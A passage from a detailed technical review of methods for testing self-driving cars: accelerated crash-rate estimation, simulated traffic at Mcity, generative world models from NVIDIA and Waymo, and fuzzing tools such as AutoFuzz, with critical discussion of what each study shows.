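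The chosen car draws its next action from a mixture of its ordinary probabilities and the products, which the software scales to add up to 1. Here is an invented example with equal parts of each:

| Action | Probability in ordinary traffic | Chance that it leads to a crash | Probability in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Cut in | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
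| Anything else | 0.9989 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

Every other car behaves as usual, so its actions have a ratio of 1 and leave the weight unchanged. In simulation, the software adjusted fewer than 2% of nearby cars' actions. This reduced the number of tests from 44 million to 87,000 for one driving model and from 141 million to 23,000 for another.

The third column of the table is the weak point, because the tester doesn't know how the car under test will react and the software uses a simple stand-in model to predict when it would crash. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested one driving model using a more cautious model as the stand-in, and the estimate did not converge to the true crash rate. The cautious model avoided some situations in which the tested one crashed, so the software rarely created them.

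The estimate is still unbiased in theory, because the chosen car sometimes draws from its ordinary probabilities and can still cause the overlooked crashes. But those crashes remain as rare as in ordinary traffic, so a test of reasonable length will probably contain none. The confidence interval won't account for them, because testers calculate it from the crashes they have observed.

Yang and colleagues solved the problem by combining a normal, an aggressive and a cautious stand-in. The estimates then converged for all three driving models they tested, but the method was only 27–36 times faster than plain sampling. Adjusting the mixture to suit each model raised the speed-up to 43–46 times. These tests used a different scenario, in which one car overtakes two others, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 2021 results, but they show that a speed-up in the thousands is not guaranteed.

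### Learning from the critical moments

For the 2023 study, Feng and colleagues replaced the fixed mixture with a neural network. At each critical moment the network outputs a probability between 0.001 and 0.999, and the most dangerous nearby car makes its most threatening move with that probability.

The network learned by reinforcement learning, in which a training algorithm scores the outcome of each simulation with a reward and adjusts the weights to make high rewards more likely. A test without a crash earned zero, and a test with a crash earned

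reward = −W₁ × W₂,

where W₁ is the likelihood ratio under the network's current probabilities and W₂ is the ratio under the probabilities that generated the training data. Averaged over many tests, this reward equals minus the mean squared weight of the crashes, which is the part of the estimate's variance that the network can change. The best strategy is therefore to provoke the crashes that contribute most to the true rate, so that none of them has a large weight.

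Punishing crashes can also bias the estimate if the network generates its own training data. Its score can then improve if it never provokes the crashes that carry large weights, which leaves those crashes out of the estimate. When Feng and colleagues trained a network this way, it underestimated the crash rate. They avoided the problem by generating the data with a fixed rule, under which the dangerous car made its threatening move 1% of the time.

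Most of the data also contains nothing to learn from. When the nearest car is 100 metres away, its next action doesn't affect whether a crash follows. Feng and colleagues call such steps uncritical. Their method, dense reinforcement learning, removes these steps from the training data and joins the remaining ones. In one simulated crash, a driver cut in and forced the tested car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another driver changed lanes and hit it. Removing the 28 uncritical steps in between links the crash directly to both drivers' decisions.

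To measure the benefit, Feng and colleagues trained two networks on a simpler task, causing as many crashes as possible by controlling the eight nearest cars. The network trained on all the data made no progress, while the one trained without the uncritical steps, which made up 99.3% of the total, learned to raise the crash rate. They also proved that removing these steps leaves the average training signal unchanged and cuts its variance by about 99.3%. The size of the reduction depends on the assumption that the signal is equally noisy at critical and uncritical steps, which they consider reasonable only early in training.

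### A two-thousandfold saving

With the trained traffic, measuring AV-I's crash rate took an average of 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. Longer drives gave similar savings:

| Road and length of each test | Tests with plain sampling | Tests with trained traffic | Speed-up | Distance with trained traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times | 23,000 miles |
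| Two lanes, 2 km | 48 million | 24,000 | 2,000 times | 30,000 miles |
| Two lanes, 4 km | 29 million | 13,000 | 2,200 times | 32,000 miles |
| Three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times | 28,000 miles |

In a simulation of a busy German roundabout, the number of tests fell from 8.9 million to 3,760. These results amount to about 99.9% to 99.96% fewer tests. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing*, the university's announcement, gives 99.99%, which would mean a speed-up of 10,000 times.

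In the 400-metre tests, AV-I crashed at a raw rate of 3.21 × 10⁻³, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic. Each crash was therefore weighted, on average, as 1/20,000 of a crash. If all the weights had been equal, about 9,400 tests would have been enough. The method needed almost ten times as many because the weights were uneven, so it could still be improved.

To check the correction, the researchers also ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the crash rates from the two kinds of traffic agreed, both in total and for each type of crash. But at 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per test, the ordinary traffic produced only about 37 crashes, so the total rate is known to within 27% and the rate for each type much less precisely. The comparison rules out a large error in the correction, but the mathematical proof is better evidence against a small bias.

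### A real car among virtual ones

Feng and colleagues then tested a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware on two tracks, a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility (ACM) in Ypsilanti and Mcity's network of urban streets in Ann Arbor. In these mixed-reality tests, roadside radio units sent the car's position to the traffic simulator and the virtual cars' positions back to the car, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds.

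| Site | Tests driven | Tests needed with plain sampling | Implied crashes per million tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 156 | 25 million | 1.2 |
| Mcity | 117 | 21 million | 1.4 |

The last column comes from the formula for plain sampling and is consistent with the researchers' graphs. The researchers do not state the total distance or the number of crashes. If each ACM test was one lap, the car drove about 390 miles there. Reaching the required precision in so few tests would take at least about 25 virtual crashes at each site, even if every crash had the same weight.

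The claim that the method is up to 100,000 times faster comes from these track trials, which used a simplified traffic model. In simulation, the method still required thousands of tests of this length, too many for an academic group to drive. For the track, the researchers therefore replaced the frequencies from recorded driving with standard formulas for following and changing lanes, with some randomness added. The trials show that the equipment works and that a real car can complete the procedure, but they don't give a realistic crash rate for Autoware.

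The trials did not test perception either. Autoware received the virtual cars' positions by radio and located itself with a detailed map and high-precision GPS. The researchers also drew the virtual cars into the camera images, but the planner used the radio messages, which gave it a complete but slightly delayed list of the virtual cars. The 2021 paper had already listed the lack of perception tests as a limitation.

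### Unbiased compared with what?

Feng and colleagues describe their estimates as unbiased, meaning that they have the same expected value as plain sampling in the simulated traffic, and their proof supports this. They also state that results in this traffic can represent a car's safety in the real world. The proof does not support that claim, which depends on whether the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

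In the example of the driver who cuts in, suppose real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes. The true crash rate is then 2 in 100,000, but importance sampling still gives 1 in 100,000. More tests would only narrow the interval around this wrong estimate.

Such an error is easy to make because crashes depend on rare behaviour, and the recordings contain little of it. The 2021 traffic model used 186 million data points, recorded ten times a second at speeds between 20 and 40 metres per second. If each point is one moment of one car's driving, they cover roughly 230,000 to 460,000 miles. The researchers cite an average of 479,000 miles between highway crashes for American drivers, so the recordings may contain one crash or none. Even if the model matches ordinary speeds and gaps well, it may still get dangerous behaviour wrong.

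The model also simplifies how drivers interact. Each simulated driver chooses an action independently of what the others are choosing at that moment, and completes a lane change within one second. Real drivers often take longer, and another driver may notice and make room. These simplifications could make the crash rate too high or too low, and we cannot tell which from importance sampling.

### TeraSim and Mcity's driving test

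The Michigan group has since tried to make rare behaviour more realistic. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source traffic simulator, developed with engineers from the truck maker Isuzu, that adds pedestrians, cyclists and roadworks. Each kind of dangerous behaviour has a trigger and a probability. For example, a driver less than 20 metres behind a much slower car may fail to brake. Testers can adjust the probabilities until the simulated crash rate matches real crash statistics.

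In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Liu, Yan and colleagues used TeraSim to simulate traffic at Mcity. Their simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, which they took as confirmation that the traffic is realistic. The match is weaker evidence if they had adjusted the simulation's probabilities to produce it. Predicting crashes on roads whose records weren't used in any adjustment would be a stronger check. Even that would not show how human drivers behave around an automated car, which may brake or hesitate where they don't expect it.

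That difference matters in one of TeraSim's examples. A driver cut in front of a simulated car running Autoware, which braked to a complete stop and then pulled away so slowly that the driver behind ran into it. How often such a crash happens on real roads depends on how closely people follow a self-driving car that hesitates, which can't be measured from recordings of people driving among other people.

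Both studies estimated a crash rate for Autoware Universe, the latest version of the software, in simulation:

| | Sun and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drives | About 6,000 | About 3,500 |
| Autoware crashes per million miles | 4,160 | 3,010 |
| Human benchmark, crashes per million miles | 1.86 | 3.00 |
| Ratio to the human benchmark | About 2,200 | About 1,000 |

Most of the difference between the two ratios comes from the human benchmark. Sun and colleagues gave the planner the true positions of all road users and the state of the traffic lights, so their figure leaves out any crashes that perception errors would cause.

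These rates are much higher than the 1.4 crashes per million tests implied by the 2023 trial at Mcity. Even if each of those tests had covered only a tenth of a mile, Liu and colleagues' rate would be about 200 times higher. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the traffic model, because the Autoware version had changed and a simulation replaced the real car. But the simplified traffic of 2023 probably explains much of the difference. Both sets of estimates could be unbiased in Feng and colleagues' sense.

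Autoware crashed so often that estimating its crash rate hardly required importance sampling. At 3,010 crashes per million miles, it would crash about 30 times in 10,000 miles of plain sampling. Importance sampling becomes essential for a car about as safe as a human driver, but the published demonstrations at that level used simple driving models or the simplified traffic on the tracks.

The simulated drives were more useful for finding faults. In one small roundabout, Autoware planned a path around a car edging in, then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, so a tester would have been unlikely to write a scenario for it. Liu and colleagues reported the fault to Autoware's developers, who fixed it. In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light, because Autoware's prediction module ignored traffic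 lights.

Liu and colleagues call these simulated drives the Driving Intelligence Test, the second half of a proposed assessment for automated cars. The first half, the Driver Licensing Test, consists of set scenarios at several levels of difficulty, which the researchers choose by comparing the braking a situation requires with how hard human drivers brake. They run each case in a scenario three times, and the car fails the scenario if it collides even once. Autoware passed 6 of 14 scenarios in simulation. It avoided pedestrians in all 50 cases at a crosswalk but hit them in 26 of 33 cases away from one.

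The Licensing Test can also be run on commercial cars. At Mcity, a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 faced a dummy car turning across its path and a dummy child crossing the road. The Tesla used its own sensors, so this test did include perception, and it passed all ten cases. A car that failed a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of passing ten in a row, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence. In an undated opinion article in The Hill, Mcity reported that it had run the Licensing Test on a range of commercial systems and found faults that their makers needed to correct, and it described the full two-part assessment as proven on open-source software.

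Henry Liu, who directs Mcity and co-wrote all of the Michigan studies, wants the US government to require automated cars to pass a national driver's test before they use public roads (Fortune, 2024). He also has an interest in the method, because the university's patent application for it names him as an inventor. A government could adopt the Licensing Test without much help from manufacturers, because the test needs only a track, dummies and a car. Estimating a crash rate is harder without their help, because the tester needs either the driving software, to run it in a simulator, or a way to send virtual cars to the real one. The Tesla at Mcity did not accept data about virtual cars, and its cameras cannot detect them.

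## Waymo and NVIDIA world models: testing in generated sensor data

A tester can add virtual cars to the list of objects that a modular stack's planner receives, as the Michigan group did with Autoware. A pure end-to-end model computes a path directly from camera images, so a simulated test has to supply the images.

Recorded images show the road only from the path the human driver took. If the model steers half a metre further left than the driver did, the next frame should show a parked van from a slightly different angle. A closed-loop test therefore needs a new image for every position the car reaches.

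### Three sources of images

CARLA and LGSVL use game engines, which compute images from three-dimensional models built by artists. A game engine can draw a scene from any position, but its surfaces, light and camera noise differ from real ones, so a network may behave differently than it would on real images. Software can restyle the video to look more real, but *DriveCtrl* (2026) suggests that the restyling must also preserve the shapes and motion in the original video.

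Reconstruction starts from a recorded drive. In Gaussian splatting, the most common method, an algorithm places very many small, translucent, coloured blobs in space and adjusts them until pictures rendered from the recorded camera positions match the recorded pictures. This works well near the recorded path. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared three end-to-end models on real nuScenes images and on reconstructions of them, and the models predicted motion almost equally well on both. When the simulated car leaves the recorded path, its view can include things the camera never recorded, such as the far side of a parked van, and the pictures develop blur, ghost images and holes. Walking pedestrians are also difficult to reconstruct, because their limbs change position from frame to frame.

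A generative world model is a network trained on video to generate the next frames from the previous ones and the car's movements. It can invent a plausible far side for the van, add snow, or put a mattress on the roof of a car. However, nobody has a recording to compare the invented parts with. The network may also follow the car's steering poorly, and its pictures may get worse as it generates new frames from its own earlier ones.

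### From a steering decision to the next frame

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a world model from the chip maker NVIDIA that is fast enough for closed-loop tests. It runs inside AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source driving simulator, and the two repeat these steps:

1. The driving model under test receives the latest frames and outputs a path.
2. AlpaSim works out where the car and the other road users will be over the next fraction of a second.
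3. Software draws a sketch of the scene from the car's new positions, with lines for lanes and crossings and shaded boxes for road users.
4. OmniDreams turns random noise into camera frames in two passes. It uses the sketch, a text prompt describing the weather and light, and a memory of recent frames. At the start of a test, it also uses one complete image that sets the appearance of the street.
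5. AlpaSim passes the new frames to the driving model.

The car's action therefore affects the pictures through the sketch. If the car steers left, the lane lines and boxes move to the right, and OmniDreams generates a street that matches them. The sketch sets the pedestrian's position, while the network fills in details such as the pedestrian's coat. The memory covers only the opening image and about the last second, so a van hidden behind a lorry for longer than that could reappear in a different colour.

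OmniDreams generates frames in batches of 8 for a single front camera and 16 for four cameras. At 30 frames a second, 16 frames last 533 milliseconds. AlpaSim has to fix everyone's movements for the whole batch, because a change halfway through would make the frames wrong. At 30 miles an hour, the car travels about 7 metres during a 16-frame batch. If a pedestrian steps out just after a batch begins, the driving model cannot respond until the next batch. A test could therefore produce a collision that a car replanning ten times a second would avoid.

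One of NVIDIA's GB300 processors generates the 8 front-camera frames in 118 milliseconds, or 68 frames a second. For four cameras, one processor generates 12 frames a second and 16 processors generate 105. Reconstruction needs much less computing.

The speed also reduces realism somewhat. The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which uses a network to summarise many real and generated clips as lists of numbers and compares the two distributions. A lower value means the generated clips resemble real ones more closely. Switching OmniDreams to a faster component for turning the model's output into pixels raised its FVD from 24.8 to 45.4.

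The researchers trained Cosmos-Predict 2.5, NVIDIA's general video model, on 16,600 hours of driving, then on another 4,944 hours with detailed maps and boxes. The recordings come from 15 countries. In a final stage, OmniDreams was trained on frames it had generated itself, because small errors in one batch carry over into the next and build up, as steering errors do in a closed-loop test. This reduced the deterioration but did not remove it. In 20-second runs, the FVD rose from 96 in the first five seconds to 268 in the last five.

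### Four driving models in two simulators

To find out whether OmniDreams gives useful test results, NVIDIA's researchers ran four driving models through 501 scenes of 20 seconds each, once with images from OmniDreams and once with images from NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction software. These closed-loop simulation tests included perception because each driving model processed the images itself.

Three of the driving models were versions of Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA network with about 10 billion weights. One version used four cameras, one used two, and one used a single camera. The fourth model had about 2 billion weights, and the researchers made it by retraining OmniDreams to output a path instead of video. This model ranked first in both simulators on collisions and departures from the road combined, followed by the four-camera, two-camera and one-camera versions of Alpamayo.

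The matching order is weaker evidence that OmniDreams can stand in for the real world than the researchers suggest when they call it "direct evidence". Two random orderings of four models would agree one time in 24. But any usable simulator should rank the three Alpamayo versions by their number of cameras, since Alpamayo drives better with more. That leaves only the fourth model's position to chance, so two simulators would agree one time in four by luck.

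The comparison also used NuRec in place of real drives. To justify this, the researchers counted an incident only while the car was within 4 metres of the recorded path, where a reconstruction is most accurate. Developers need a generative model mainly beyond that distance, where the researchers compared only how realistic the videos looked. NuRec's FVD rose sharply with distance from the path, while OmniDreams's stayed much steadier. This shows that OmniDreams still produces convincing video after a swerve, but not that a driving model would react to that video as it would on the road.

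The perception tests have a similar gap. BEVFormer, one of the detectors in the RoboBEV benchmark, scored 0.400 for detecting vehicles in frames generated by the final version of OmniDreams and 0.378 in frames from an earlier, slower version. These scores compare versions of OmniDreams, but a tester would also need BEVFormer's score on real frames of the same scenes to learn how many vehicles it missed because of the generated images.

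### What Waymo has shown and what it has measured

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive scenes. Waymo's model produces lidar points as well as camera images, since Waymo's cars use both. Engineers can control it by changing the car's driving, by rearranging the road, traffic lights and other road users, or by describing the weather or an entire scene in words.

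Waymo's examples of generated scenes include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, and an elephant and a broken-down lorry in the road. Waymo's cars had never recorded many of these events, so the model draws on what Genie 3 learned from other video. It can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded. The model has to estimate the lidar points because no laser measured the place.

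Waymo proposes using its world model to check, among other things, whether a car that gave way could safely have gone first. The answer depends on how the generated driver in the other car reacts. If generated drivers brake more readily than real ones, going first will look safer than it is.

The announcement consists of videos and descriptions, with no benchmark results or independent evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. The videos show that the model can produce such scenes. Waymo also says that the scenes are realistic and that practising on them prepares its cars for rare events, but the announcement doesn't establish either claim. Wayve, a British developer, has made a stronger claim about its GAIA-3 world model. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, early studies show that tests in GAIA-3 closely mirror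 real driving results. However, "closely" could mean a correlation of 0.7 or 0.99, and the difference would matter a great deal to a safety engineer.

Waymo has published measurements for an earlier and much smaller video model. In *Drive&Gen*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave an end-to-end planner real clips and generated versions with the same road layout, traffic and weather. The tests were open-loop, and the clips were 1.7 seconds long and only 128 by 128 pixels.

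The planner's output is partly random, so the researchers sampled ten of its paths for each real clip and ten for the generated version. They measured the distance between the two sets, then shuffled the 20 paths into two new sets 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled pairs were further apart than the original pair, they concluded that the planner had reacted differently to the generated clip. Perfect generated clips would pass this test 95% of the time.

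| Generated clips | Passed the test | Planner's error after 5 s, compared with real clips | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as the real clip | 69.6% | +14% | 40 |
| No information about where road users are | 55.3% | +49% | 39 |
| Changed to rain | 69.3% | +16% | 151 |
| Changed to night | 67.7% | +16% | 493 |

Wang and colleagues describe the planner's responses to real and generated clips as broadly similar. The 69.6% pass rate is weaker evidence of this than it appears, because more than half the clips passed even when the video model had no information about where the other cars were (second row). Other traffic may not have affected the path in many scenes, or ten paths may be too few to reveal a difference. In either case, a pass does not prove that the real and generated clips are equivalent.

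The same row shows why FVD is a poor guide to whether a video is suitable for testing. Putting the cars in the wrong places made the planner much less accurate but hardly changed the FVD. Changing the scene to night hardly changed the planner's error but raised the FVD twelvefold, mainly because night driving was rare in the real clips used for comparison. The planner may work well in the dark, or the generated night scenes may be too easy. Detectors lose much of their accuracy on real night images, which is a reason to suspect that the generated scenes are too easy.

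### Does a simulated failure predict a real one?

Most published checks compare one simulator with another. *Instant NuRec* (2026) reports that a faster reconstruction method ranks driving models in the same order as NuRec over 140 scenes. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a strong correlation between scores from its approximation of a closed-loop test, which needs less computation, and scores in the nuPlan simulator. Such results help a developer choose a simulator that needs less computation, but they apply to real roads only if results from the more demanding simulator do.

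The best direct evidence comes from another NVIDIA study, *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It compared real drives with simulated reruns by the same driving system in a reconstruction of the same places. The drives included 138 events at intersections and 75 on curves. The correlation between real and simulated results was above 0.9 for both the closest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the lane centre.

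They used this correlation to get more out of a small number of real drives. Their estimate of the real average is

estimate = F − β(G − G′),

where F is the average real result, G is the average simulated result for the same drives, and G′ is the average over many additional simulated drives. The factor β depends on how closely the real and simulated results are related. Suppose the average gap to the nearest vehicle is 10 metres in simulations of the real drives but 9 metres in the larger set. The real drives were probably a little easier than usual, so the formula lowers the real average by about a metre.

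With n real drives, k additional simulated ones and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate falls by a share of

ρ² × k / (n + k).

At intersections, 781 additional simulations reduced the variance of the average gap by 82.9%. Reaching the same precision with real driving alone would have taken 807 events instead of 138. The method is safe with a poor simulator, because a low correlation makes β small and leaves the real average almost unchanged. When Luo and colleagues tried it on a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3%.

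These results support using reconstructions to estimate averages but provide little evidence about failures. The closest gap probably depends more on the street than on the driving, because a narrow road full of parked cars produces a small gap in both the real drive and the simulation. The method also cannot estimate the rate of crashes, because 138 real events will probably include none, and a correlation cannot be calculated when every real value is zero. Luo and colleagues say that rare failures need separate tests. Their simulator was also a reconstruction, so the correlation does not apply to generated worlds.

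As another kind of check, *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from comma.ai that people already use on real roads, in 433 reconstructed scenes. Openpilot scored zero in 247 of them (57%), usually because it left the road or the planned route. It keeps to a lane and follows the car ahead, but it does not accept a route and cannot turn at junctions, which many of the scenes required. It also tended to slow to a stop in simulation. The 57% is therefore not an estimate of how often openpilot fails on real roads.

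The researchers then retrained 5% of openpilot's weights on a mix of human driving recordings and situations the car had reached in simulation, and called the result Lao Siji. It scored zero in only about 35 scenes. They compared both versions with other end-to-end models on four benchmarks. AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey are closed-loop tests in reconstructed scenes, and NAVSIM is an open-loop test on recordings. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ.

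| Model | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey | NAVSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 | 93.7 |
| WA-JEPA | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 | 91.7 |
| AutoVLA | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 | 89.5 |
| py123d_garage | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 | 88.6 |
| Lao Siji | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 | 88.5 |
| openpilot | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 | 82.0 |

DrivoR has the best open-loop score but ranks no higher than third in any closed-loop test, which fits what Ul Haq and colleagues found with simpler networks. Results also differ between the closed-loop tests. In AlpaSim, py123d_garage scores more than twice as high as WA-JEPA, but the two are level in HUGSIM. Both py123d_garage and Lao Siji had trained in AlpaSim, while WA-JEPA had not. Gao and colleagues therefore say that the scores of models new to the simulator reflect the unfamiliar surroundings as much as the quality of the driving.

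The other cars in these AlpaSim tests also distorted the results, because they repeated their recorded movements whatever the car under test did. Gao and colleagues examined 35 of Lao Siji's front collisions for which they knew the human driver's timing. In 31 of them, Lao Siji was ahead of the human driver's timing, typically by two seconds. Lao Siji may have pulled out dangerously, but a real driver in the other car might also have braked for it.

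*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested the same control networks in a generated world and on real robots, a comparison that is missing for driving. Each of the four tasks was run from 20 starting positions. Real and generated scores had a strong positive correlation in every task, although the generated scores were somewhat biased. The starting positions came from the kind of situation the world model had trained on, so the result does not cover unusual events.

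A similar experiment with cars should measure how serious the simulator's ranking errors are, as well as the correlation. *SimFoundry* (2026) explains a suitable measure. For each model, it finds the largest difference in real performance from any model that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences across all the models. Suppose three driving models pass 95%, 94% and 70% of real tests. If a simulator swaps the top two, the average is 0.7 percentage points, which hardly matters. If it swaps the bottom two, the average is 16 points, and the error could lead a developer to release a much worse model.

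### What a generated world has to prove

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, explain why such evidence is particularly important for world models. Engineers can check a conventional simulator's brakes and sensors against physics or measurements. A world model has learned its behaviour from recordings, mostly of competent human drivers. It has therefore had few examples of what follows when a car steers towards a kerb or brakes far too late, and a bad driving model will do exactly these things. They propose five levels of evidence:

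| Level | What a developer has to show |
|---|---|
| 0 | The video looks realistic |
| 1 | Different driving actions produce suitably different video |
| 2 | The results hold within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the simulator rejects tests outside them |
| 3 | Engineers can tell whether the simulator or the driving model caused a failure |
| 4 | Results within the stated conditions predict results on the road |

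They tested two public world models, Vista and Epona, on parts of the lower levels by commanding manoeuvres and using another network to identify the manoeuvre in each video. Vista had the slightly better FVD (151 against 159, where lower is better), but it carried out only 33% of the commands correctly, compared with 54% for Epona and 12.5% for random choice. Vista's car stayed within an average of 1.8 metres of the commanded path for 1.6 seconds, and Epona's for 3.2 seconds. Both models were poor at starting and stopping, the movements that matter most when a pedestrian crosses.

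OmniDreams may do better because it receives a new sketch of the road for every batch of frames. It ranked driving models in the same order as a reconstruction did. This resembles the evidence for level 4, except that level 4 calls for a comparison with real roads.

### Training and testing with the same model

Passing a test in generated video is weaker evidence of safety when the same world model also generated the driving model's training video. Suppose 5% of pedestrians wear dark coats at night, and a driving model misses 30% of them but only 1% of other pedestrians. On the road, it misses 2.45% of all pedestrians. If the world model always draws pedestrians in clear outline, the generated test would show a miss rate of only 1%. If engineers then train the driving model on more of this video and halve its error on clearly visible pedestrians, the generated test will show a 50% improvement,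 but the real miss rate will fall only to about 2%, an improvement of 19%. Running more generated tests would not reveal the problem, because pedestrians who are hard to see are missing from both the training and the test video.

NVIDIA's ranking raises this concern because the driving model that did best in OmniDreams was itself a retrained OmniDreams. It also came first in NuRec, so an advantage in images generated by OmniDreams can't fully explain its ranking. But NuRec is not a completely independent check, since both simulators and all four driving models came from NVIDIA. The researchers have also trained a version of OmniDreams to repair blurred and missing areas in reconstructions. If NuRec used those repairs, agreement between the two simulators would be weaker evidence, because OmniDreams would have generated part of the images in both.

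Even if a simulator matches real results for existing driving models, it may not do so for new ones. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a review, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar models may misjudge one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the generated world. Training a model inside the simulator makes this more likely, because it rewards any behaviour that scores well there.

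*FlowSim* (Wu, 2026) skips images and predicts the internal signals that a driving model's perception layers would produce for the next frame, then passes them directly to the later layers. This saves computation and avoids unrealistic images, but like other tests that bypass perception, it cannot reveal that the perception layers would miss a pedestrian. It also ties the test even more closely to the tested model, because retraining the perception layers would change the signals that the simulator has to predict.

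Testing on real recordings that neither the world model nor the driving model has trained on avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues used this check when they trained Waymo's planner on a million generated clips followed by real ones. On real test clips, the planner's error after five seconds fell by 2.8%, compared with 1.0% after additional training on real clips alone. The gain is small, but it cannot come from a flaw that the training and test videos share. However, the check was open-loop, and it works only for recorded events, so Waymo cannot use it for a tornado, which its cars have never recorded.

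## Volvo Cars engineers assess seventeen test methods

Researchers who invent a test method usually also choose the driving system, the simulator and the measure of success, but a carmaker has to make the method work with its own software and recordings. For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked engineers at one car company what they most needed to know about testing, looked for papers that might help, and asked the engineers what they thought of those papers. The study does not name the company, but two of its four authors work at Volvo Cars.

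### Twelve questions, five raters

Four engineers proposed 12 questions. Five engineers, only one of whom had helped write the questions, then rated the importance and urgency of each from 1 to 5.

| Question, shortened | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| How does end-to-end rather than modular design change testing? | 4.40 |
| How can we argue that tests of an end-to-end system are complete? | 4.40 |
| How do we show that a simulation is credible? | 4.20 |
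| How do we adapt methods such as unit testing to end-to-end systems? | 4.00 |
| How can we reuse safety evidence after retraining and updates? | 3.80 |
| How do we test the quality of the data? | 3.60 |
| How can we argue that tests of any automated driving system are complete? | 3.40 |
| How do we define scenario-based testing systematically? | 3.40 |
| How do we handle an infinite number of scenarios? | 3.20 |
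| Which coverage measures can we use? | 3.20 |
| How do we cover the ODD and its rare cases? | 2.80 |
| Which coverage figures define "enough testing" in closed loop? | 2.80 |

Five engineers gave ratings, so a mean of 4.40 is a total of 22 points and a mean of 4.20 is a total of 21. If one engineer had changed one rating by a point, the credibility of simulation could have tied with the two questions that Song and colleagues chose for their search.

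The researchers found 1,389 papers and selected 17. Only one was about completeness, and the other 16 present methods for generating critical scenarios, which are unusually difficult or dangerous ones. The researchers had broadened their search terms because few papers matched the original wording. As a result, most of the 16 show how to make an end-to-end model fail, which is only part of what the engineers had asked.

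In a final workshop, 21 engineers discussed each paper after hearing a summary, and judged the methods from these presentations. Thirteen of them had taken no part in the earlier steps. Song and colleagues report the main points of the discussion without counting opinions, so readers cannot tell how many engineers shared a verdict such as "highly valuable".

### AutoFuzz: breeding traffic violations

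Fuzzing is an established way to find bugs in ordinary software. A program makes many small changes to an input and runs the software on each version until it fails. But random changes to a traffic scenario often produce impossible situations, such as a car that starts inside a building.

Zhong, Kaiser and Ray (2021), in *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles*, avoided this with a grammar. It lists the objects, weather and movements that the simulator accepts, the range of each value, and rules connecting them, for example that one car may drive at no more than half the speed of another. Their tool, AutoFuzz, repeats these steps:

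1. A genetic algorithm combines the parameters of earlier scenarios that came close to a violation and changes some values at random.
2. The tool discards new scenarios that closely resemble violations it has already found.
3. A small neural network, trained on all earlier runs, estimates how likely each remaining scenario is to cause a violation, and the tool keeps the most promising ones.
4. Where the estimate is fairly low, the tool adjusts the parameters in the direction that raises it, much as an adversarial attack adjusts pixels, while obeying the grammar.
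5. The simulator runs the scenarios and adds the results to the network's training data.

The network saves time because each simulation takes about 40 seconds. Its task is difficult because a violation can depend on a narrow range of values. In one scenario, a car slowed down in front of the tested car and hid a pedestrian. The tested car hit the pedestrian when the car in front was moving at 3 metres per second, but not at 2 or 4.

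Zhong and colleagues ran AutoFuzz in the CARLA simulator on LBC, an end-to-end model that drives from camera images, and on two rule-based controllers that received the true positions of other road users. In 700 simulations of each, AutoFuzz found 575 different violations by LBC and 80 and 70 by the two rule-based controllers. They also tested Apollo 6.0, including its lidar perception, in another simulator. AutoFuzz found an average of 76 different collisions in 240 simulations of Apollo, compared with 51 for the best of the other methods. In one collision Apollo detected a pedestrian too late, and in another it detected a lorry in time but chose the wrong speed.

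These totals depend on how much violations must differ to be counted separately. In one comparison, AutoFuzz found 169 violations when half of the parameters had to differ by at least 10% of their range, but only 35 when they had to differ by 20%. As with DeepTest's failures, many of these violations may share a single cause.

The violations were useful for retraining. A rule-based controller drove 100 scenarios that LBC had failed, and the researchers retrained LBC on images from the successful drives. In each of four scenario types, the retrained model passed between 75 and 100 of another 100 scenarios that the original had failed. The original might have passed some of these on a second attempt without retraining, because simulation results vary between runs. The test also could not show whether LBC had got worse at scenarios it used to pass.

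The Volvo engineers found AutoFuzz promising but could not use it yet. Many of their scenarios are recordings that they cannot fully search or alter, and their tools do not support simulation at the scale AutoFuzz needs.

### CCTest: the hardest case that physics allows

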